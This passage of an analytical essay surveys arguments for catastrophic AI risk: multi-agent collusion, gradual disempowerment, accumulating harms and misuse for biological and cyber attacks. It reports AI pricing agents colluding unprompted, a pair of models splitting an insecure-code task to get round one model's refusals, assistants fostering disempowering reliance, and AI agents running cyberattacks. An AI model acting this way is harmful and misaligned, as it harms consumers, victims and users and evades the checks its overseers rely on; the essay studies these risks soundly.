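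Christiano accepts this. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared using AI to delegating work to 100 billion employees. Doing so creates "some collective system much more powerful than humans", even if no member of it stands out. In his view, people could not later reverse the changes, because the system could stop them and almost every worker would by then be an AI that opposed going back.

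Human institutions could also become stronger by using AI. A tax office with automated inspectors might follow an automated company's accounts better than today's inspectors follow a human-run company's. The risk depends on the gap between firms and their overseers, which depends on politics and budgets as well as technology. Critch allows for this in the third version of the argument, but assumes that competition between countries would weaken the rules anyway.

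In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of many weaker agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might divide up the work, a second search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth write code to analyse trends. None of them could produce the report alone. The economic reason to expect such networks is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically, arguing that systems of specialised agents can learn more efficiently than one ever-larger model.

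A patchwork would be hard to recognise. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network that forms as agents from different companies find one another and trade has no release to test it before. Its ability might grow slowly, or jump when somebody adds a program that assigns tasks better. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They also propose keeping markets for AI agents separate from the open internet and from real financial systems, and having people check any action that affects the outside world. A company that accepted these conditions would lose some of the speed that made its agents worth using, the kind of sacrifice Critch's boards could not agree to make.

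Some evidence suggests that models can do things together that none of them can do alone. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 study in which researchers asked two models to produce insecure computer code. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, because the stronger one refused harmful requests and the weaker one lacked the skill. When the researchers split the job so that the stronger model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. However, people did the splitting, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective with goals of its own that posed an obvious risk.

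### What happens when AI agents interact?

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when shops agree to keep prices high. More capable agents should be better at avoiding miscoordination. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, so greater ability may make them worse.

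One of their own experiments shows how two AI systems that each work correctly can fail together. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. With it, they failed in 31 of 40, although each was following the correct rules for its own country. Other researchers tested 15 models on sharing fishing grounds, pastures or limits on pollution, and even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to how current models would perform.

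Such failures can occur even without rival owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examine networks of agents within a single organisation that controls them. They warn that agents with individually sensible objectives can still produce a poor result for the organisation, so testing each agent separately is not enough. This supports Critch's claim that fixing every system may not fix the whole, though at a much smaller scale than he had in mind.

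Another experiment is evidence against his view. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which language models played a game where cooperation benefits everyone but selfishness brings a short-term advantage. Successful strategies were passed to the next generation of players. Groups of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. If competitive pressure determined the outcome regardless of which model was playing, changing the model should have made little difference.

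The best-studied case is pricing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that companies could plausibly use language models to set real prices because they would not need expensive training for their market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 agents in a simulated market quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered prices. In simulated auctions, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. Reading a model's written reasoning did not reliably expose collusion, and even the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its behaviour kept prices too high.

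*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested how easily such arrangements break down. Its agents set prices repeatedly and could see how their rivals responded. When the agents were identical and gave future profits nearly as much weight as present ones, DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by 22% and a newer commercial model raised them by 57%. When the agents gave weight mainly to immediate profit, the newer model's prices fell by 29%, more than DeepSeek-R1's. In one pairing of a larger and a smaller model, the larger one reasoned that it should charge slightly less than its rival to win customers without starting a price war. The agents also responded to a plain instruction to avoid collusion, which the simpler pricing programs in earlier research could not have interpreted.

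The newer model was therefore better at colluding when collusion was advantageous, as Hammond and colleagues would expect. But its behaviour also depended heavily on how its owner set it up, and regulators could make rules about that.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but the same thing seems to have happened in a real market with much simpler software. German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. According to the study that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins then rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all areas with more than one station. AI agents may soon do much more buying and selling. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) lists a blueprint for shopping and merchant agents that Anthropic released in September 2026.

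Drivers in Germany paid more for petrol, and the extra money went to the station owners. Christiano would predict this, since the software harmed outsiders while serving the companies that used it. In the production web scenario, the owners eventually lose as well, but no experiment has yet produced that result.

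## Could gradual harms add up to a permanent loss?

Two papers argue that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe without a takeover, through harms that each look manageable. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes damage that builds up until a shock makes civilisation collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes institutions that keep running but no longer need people, and so stop serving them.

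Writers often treat Kasirzadeh's account and gradual disempowerment as the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" much as Kasirzadeh would, as disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. It then illustrates the definition with a story of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live. But disruptions keep damaging society in Kasirzadeh's account, whereas the economy and the government may work better than ever during gradual disempowerment.

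### Many harms and one shock

In the classical picture of AI risk, which the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Kasirzadeh calls *decisive*, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In her *accumulative* alternative, less severe disruptions gradually wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems trivial on its own. She also thinks the social harms of AI, such as misinformation and surveillance, should not be studied separately from existential risk, because they could lead to an existential catastrophe.

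Her example is the "perfect storm MISTER", a story set in 2040 and named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this story, faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier germs. Democracies watch their citizens nearly as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

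Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so distrustful that nobody can easily restore order. Once-minor faults in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The reasoning behind the story comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. A disturbance such as a software fault can spread from part to part, as when the failure of one power station overloads others, and feedback may amplify it. If pressure builds slowly past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In the classical case, one AI reaches every part of the system unchecked. Kasirzadeh's alternative involves many separate AI systems that each damage a few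 parts, until the accumulated damage leaves society less able to correct the next problem.

A toy model, which is not hers, shows why the loss of self-correction matters so much. Let *H* be the damage that society is carrying, and let AI add *d* units of new damage each year. Society repairs half of the damage each year when there is very little of it, but the repaired share drops by 5 percentage points for every unit of damage:

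yearly change in *H* = *d* − (0.5 − 0.05*H*) × *H*

| New damage each year (*d*) | Damage settles at | Damage runs away above | Shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.3 | Never settles | Any level | None |

These invented numbers illustrate the pattern Kasirzadeh describes. When new damage rises by half, from 0.8 to 1.2 units a year, the shock needed to cause a collapse falls to a third of its size. If society instead always repaired half of the damage, however bad things got, the total would level off at 2.6 even with 1.3 new units a year, and society would recover from any shock. The argument therefore depends on whether harm from AI weakens society's ability to repair itself.

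The claim that gradual harms could add up to a collapse is most plausible for manipulation and distrust, because people need reliable information to notice and fix other problems. A permanent collapse is harder to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could share vaccines and supplies. Close connections explain why a collapse might spread to every country, but not why all of them would fail to rebuild.

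### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human labour and thought. This dependence gives people influence even when nobody is trying to exert it, but its importance is easy to miss because institutions have always needed people. If AI does the work instead, this influence disappears, and explicit control may weaken too.

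Most people influence the economy by earning wages and spending them. If AI takes over their work, their wages become a smaller part of all spending, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Many of a firm's customers may be other automated firms, as in Critch's production web. People may also let AI decide what they buy and how they invest, because it decides better. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to secure even basic needs. They compare people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, which have no say in how the farm is run.

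Culture also depends on people, since a story or custom survives only if somebody passes it on. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out, because they abandon it or their community fails. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers. Harmful ideas could become less likely to die out, because ideas could spread by exploiting human weaknesses or by suiting the AI systems that pass them on.

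Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, which gave even people without a vote some bargaining power. In December 1989, for example, Romania's dictator fell after the army stopped defending him and joined the protesters. An automated security force would change sides only if someone had designed it to. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI to draft its laws and run its offices would also need little from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might be very effective yet give its citizens no real part in governing.

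Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Wealthy companies can pay for lobbying and for media that change how people vote, and the resulting laws can make those companies richer. Attempts to solve a problem in one area may also move it to another. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living at a time when it needed them less.

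80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people could lose their influence gradually even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that this disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could explain why people might be unable to get it back, since strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work only against institutions that need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

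The argument is weaker on why institutions would stop serving people they no longer need. Rich countries don't need the labour of pensioners or people too ill to work, yet they spend enormous sums on them. A defender could answer that most of these people can vote, and that they have relatives who work and pay taxes. No country has ever been able to do without the labour of all its citizens, so history gives little guidance about how such a country would treat them.

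### Very different demands on AI

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires AI that can fake a video, tailor a message to its reader, track people in a crowd and help criminals break into badly secured devices. Systems in late 2026 can do all of these things to some degree. The hypothesis doesn't require them to make long plans or hide their aims, because criminals, companies and governments decide what to use them for.

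Her story about 2040 assumes more than the hypothesis does. In it, AI has taken over a large share of human work and maintains and improves itself, which current systems can't do. The story could leave out mass unemployment, but society would then be more resilient when the power failed, and the other harms would have to cause more of the damage.

Kulveit and colleagues make a much stronger assumption about ability. Their AI systems must together be able to replace people almost everywhere, including in government, policing and the arts, and must usually be better or cheaper, though no single system has to outsmart the best humans. If people were still essential in even a few places, they would keep some bargaining power, since a small number of power-station engineers can bring a country to a halt. The argument therefore assumes at least as much ability as Karnofsky did for his AI remote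 workers, which did not have to replace soldiers or mechanics. It does drop the classical case's assumption that some AI wants power and takes it.

The two risks can therefore require conflicting remedies. Using AI to defend power grids would make the blackout in the MISTER story less likely, but it would also give AI another job that people depend on. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share warnings when harms begin to compound. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend monitoring but put more emphasis on limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions.

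### Would people push back?

Both accounts may underestimate resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He says they include positive feedback, which reinforces a harm, but leave out negative feedback, which reduces it. People who feel threatened by a technology protest, strike, vote for new laws and sometimes fight, and any of these might change what happens next.

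English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, sees the beginnings of something similar today. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, activists have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to corrupt AI training data. Many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their independence.

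He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers and regulates markets more than the United States does, while China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. Kulveit and his co-authors call the disempowerment they fear "global and permanent", but these different institutions may produce different results.

People might even react before extremely powerful AI arrives. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect such AI. If enough people believed the predictions, they might restrict AI so severely that the predictions did not come true. He does not claim that this would happen smoothly or peacefully, or that anyone could predict when it would happen.

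The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she acknowledges that how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain the damage is an open question. Her story also includes plenty of conflict, but the conflict always makes matters worse. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, their governments watch them more closely. In the toy model, this corresponds to the assumption that society's repairs weaken as the damage grows. Jedlička is right that she mostly assumes this rather than showing it.

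Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They don't think the outcome is inevitable, and they suggest taxes on AI revenue and AI tools that help citizens take part in politics. They also discuss protest, but expect that AI-backed security forces could contain it.

A more basic reply follows from their argument. Many methods of resistance in Jedlička's examples work because somebody still needs the people who resist. Film studios negotiated with the striking writers because they needed them to make programmes, but a studio that could use AI instead might prefer to save the wages. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that if institutions cut out slow human deliberation, as Critch's company boards did, people would lose the skills they need to challenge AI's decisions. The paper proposes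 this chain of causes without testing it, but the first steps resemble ordinary cost-cutting.

The objection is therefore strongest before AI can replace most workers, while people still have bargaining power, and much weaker afterward. A social singularity would have to come in that earlier period, but relative disempowerment might delay it, since few people revolt while they are getting richer.

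Resistance can also fail or backfire. Jedlička acknowledges that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a government that crushes a revolt may strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He also accepts that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest interrupted them. A violent struggle over AI might be the shock that Kasirzadeh fears. Jedlička's argument gives good reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but a turbulent decline would not necessarily end better.

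### What do the figures show?

If AI were making workers less necessary, the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, should eventually fall. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it was 53.0% in American business outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that it fell 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, over the previous year.

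Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor to the decline since the pandemic and quotes an economist who says the returns on companies' investment in data centres go largely to shareholders. But in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that the official figure is misleading because it counts taxes on production and imports as part of output. Neither workers nor owners receive that money, and American customs duties had recently surged. Without those taxes, the labour share did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026. It fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use.

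Other work also suggests explanations other than AI for the fall in the labour share. Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* that the share has moved with the business cycle since the pandemic much as it did before. Shifts of activity within the economy also contributed about as much as in earlier periods. Part of the longer decline comes from the tax system. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared reports an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of it is labour income that now appears as profit. Much of this income is in fields such as medicine, finance and professional services, where owners often work in their own firms.

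Prakken's correction is persuasive, although his data stop two quarters before the record low. Total hours worked show no sign of mass replacement either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hours rose 0.2% over the year, while output rose 2.3%.

This is not strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the large loss of human influence to come once AI can replace people in most roles. Wages might hold up until then and fall quickly afterwards. A real fall in the labour share would not prove them right either, because people also have influence as voters and as owners of houses, shares and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and other capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

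*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how individuals delegate decisions. The researchers used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant Claude, without reading private messages themselves. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, or by leading them to adopt value judgments that were not their own or act against their values. Losing a skill did not count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

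Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or their way of life. Some users asked Claude to script every romantic message and tell them when to send it, and they seemed to use the replies word for word. A few later regretted messages Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

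Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users left feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users approved of conversations containing such cases more often than average, which gives less reason to hope that people will resist once AI begins to weaken their judgment. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without intending to.

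Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a connection between the two. Before AI replaces people entirely, teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams act on values that are not their own, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are still doing it. The study can't test this, because it measured the potential for harm in single conversations with one company's product. Those users were mostly making decisions about their own lives, which they could take back by closing the chat, whereas Kulveit's argument is mostly about decisions made by companies and governments.

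## Why did misuse by people move to the front?

When people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, they intend the harm, so there is no need to explain why an AI would turn against people or how a disaster could happen that nobody wants. Many of the arguments so far depend on one of those explanations. Some people already want to kill large numbers of others or rule without opposition, and many of them fail because they lack skill or helpers, either of which an AI could supply.

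When Tom Adamczewski compared the arguments in 2019, misuse was one of several that writers had only sketched. By 2026, leading AI companies were testing new models for it before release. One reason for the change is that the argument assumes relatively little about what the AI can do. Another is that researchers can run trials with existing models, giving some people an AI and others only a search engine, while they can't run a similar trial of a takeover by a superintelligence.

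### The person supplies the plan

Joseph Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous AI requires planning and strategic awareness as well as high ability at some task. In misuse, a person can supply the planning and awareness by choosing the target, keeping the plan secret and noticing when it is going wrong. The AI does only the steps that the person can't. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shows how this can work without AI. The worm was very good at one job but had no aims of its own, and the people behind it supplied years of planning and intelligence.

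An AI's unreliability is also less of an obstacle when a person directs the work, because someone who can recognise a failed step can discard it and try again.

The size of the danger depends on three quantities:

expected harm in a year = people who try × chance that each succeeds × damage from one success

*Uplift* is how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools such as web search. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that one success kills a million people.

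| Situation | People who try each year | Chance each succeeds | Chance of at least one success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| 1.4-fold uplift | 20 | 0.14% | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| 5-fold uplift | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 100,000 |
| 5-fold uplift, and more people try | 100 | 0.5% | 39% | 500,000 |

A 1.4-fold uplift adds 8,000 expected deaths a year here, although each person still fails more than 99.8% of the time. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers would have almost no chance of detecting such a small change in the success rate. The last row matters more. People seldom attempt what they think is impossible, so a tool that makes an attack look feasible may increase the number who try. Trials with volunteers can't measure this, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

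The formula leaves out the chance that police may catch people before they succeed, and that the same AI systems may help doctors and security engineers reduce the damage. It also treats the people who try as interchangeable. People with the training to make a biological weapon usually have careers and little wish to use one, and those who do want to use one usually lack the training. This mismatch has protected everyone so far, but AI could weaken it.

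### Bostrom's urn

The theory behind the argument predates most of the evidence and doesn't depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

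A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have banned physics research and confiscated glass, but other scientists would have found the method sooner or later. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few hundred would probably have done it, out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

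Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than ten years.

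An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same people could instead spend the year making a disease that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Some groups would try, since Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

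Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it doesn't follow that AI is the black ball or will produce one. But a modest increase in ordinary people's skill could then matter a great deal, because AI could make an existing kind of terrible weapon easy enough to build without having to invent a new one.

### Early studies found little effect

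OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) separates two ways AI could make biological attacks worse. AI could give more people access to known threats, or it could help someone create new ones. In the formula, access raises the first two quantities and novelty mostly raises the third. Nearly all published experiments study access.

The research organisation RAND ran one of the first such experiments, using models available in 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams play attackers and write plans, some with a language model and some without. Experts scored each plan on whether the biology and the operation would work. According to the online summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, the main comparison covered 12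 teams, and the average scores with and without a model were statistically indistinguishable. The experts judged none of the plans viable.

OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 student-level participants questions about five stages of making and using a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

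Both studies were too small to show that AI had no effect. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large differences, and the gains it did see were mostly in the same direction. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics also objected to a statistical correction that changed which of OpenAI's results counted as significant. He added that both organisations might have overstated their conclusions, since OpenAI, for example, had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. If the larger gain among experts was real, GPT-4 gave the most help to people who already knew enough to use it.

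### Better than the experts, on paper

Results on written tests changed quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about what has gone wrong in difficult laboratory work. In 2025 the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even though the experts answered questions within their own specialities. Two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon, a very different conclusion from that of RAND's earlier study.

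A model that does well on a test may still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology. They worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could choose among several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

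That comparison somewhat overstates how well the novices did against the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people also did all the multiple-choice and written tasks, and everyone knew whether they had an AI. Still, these flaws alone can't easily explain an effect this large.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, because the novices sometimes asked poor questions or failed to get the models' best answers. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

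### What happened in the laboratory

Making something in a laboratory also takes *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people normally learn by doing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI can make up for a lack of it. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that stand in for making a virus. A random half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off, and the rest had only the internet.

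Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people found the models less helpful the longer they worked with them.

The trial found signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest uplift, which would matter when many people try.

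Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad choices made before the practical work, often on a model's wrong advice, also contributed to the beginners' poor results. The obvious explanation had been that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, which no chatbot could give them. In one task, participants first had to make some choices that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had started the practical work with choices that could succeed. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task, which is a respectable rate for beginners.

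Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They therefore expect a new trial to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but they re-examined old records and did not test beginners in a laboratory with the new models. Better advice might only help more people reach a practical step where they fail.

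SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak also question whether the practical barrier is very high. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not count on inexperience to protect the public. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

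A real attack would be harder than the trials in some ways and easier in others. The volunteers had free equipment and no need to hide, while a real attacker would have to obtain everything secretly. But an attacker might have years instead of weeks, some training, and colleagues. The evidence so far gives most reason to worry about people with some relevant training, because they can tell good advice from bad and do more of the practical work themselves.

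### Cyberattacks

Computer crime has no laboratory step, so a model's skill turns into results much more directly. There is also evidence from actual crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required a team of skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication that a government was behind it.

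In most of these operations, AI agents carried out the attack or directed other programs that did. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The misuse argument describes this division of labour, which already works without a developer's most powerful models. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's leading models, Fable and Mythos.

Anthropic selected the cases because they were unusual, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The attackers mostly stole data, spied and demanded money, which is a different kind of damage from a pandemic. AI has raised the number of capable attackers and their chance of success, but the harm from each successful attack is still far below a catastrophe. An attack on power grids or hospitals could kill many people, but engineers can usually repair a network, and a computer virus can't infect a person.

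### Deciding who may use a model

AI companies have built these measurements into *safety frameworks*, policies that define dangerous levels of ability and the protections a model at each level requires. The frameworks are generally based on whether a model can help someone do a particular kind of harm, which the company can test before release, rather than on how likely a catastrophe is.

Uncertain results can be enough to trigger the protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards against the model's use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution because the model's improved test results had made the danger harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues report that one factor in the decision was a trial in which the model notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. They also note that some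 earlier uplift studies had involved only 8 to 10 people. Studies that small would be weak evidence for a scientific conclusion, but a company that waits for certainty may not get it until an attack happens.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three versions of that 2026 model as High, the lower of OpenAI's two risk levels, for both biological and cyber risk. In the company's cyber tests, the two stronger versions could find weaknesses and build parts of an attack, but they fell short of the higher level, Critical, because they could not carry out a whole attack unaided. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the strongest version, Sol, scored 73.5% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, just below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 74.2%.

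OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, only users approved by the White House could get access. OpenAI's framework does not by itself explain the restriction, since the company said its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risks. By then, the government as well as the company was deciding who could use a leading model.

Safeguards on a model that anyone can use have to sort good requests from bad ones, which is difficult in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol answered 99% of safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. The user's purpose can be even harder to judge. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that led Anthropic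 to ban accounts. But Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (*New York Times*, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists had bad intentions, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

One answer is to check who is asking instead of what they ask. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes "trusted access", which would give qualified defenders more capable tools than the public gets. This should reduce the number of dangerous people who can use a leading model while keeping most of its benefits. It does not restrict models that anyone can download, such as GLM 5.3, which built working attacks on the Firefox browser. Restricted release therefore delays misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how far downloadable models are behind the leading ones.

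### A few people with obedient machines

The second kind of misuse is the seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to take control of a country or the world. Far fewer people are in a position to try this than to attempt terrorism, but they would include heads of government, generals and the leaders of AI companies. They have a much better chance of succeeding than a terrorist does, and the results might last much longer.

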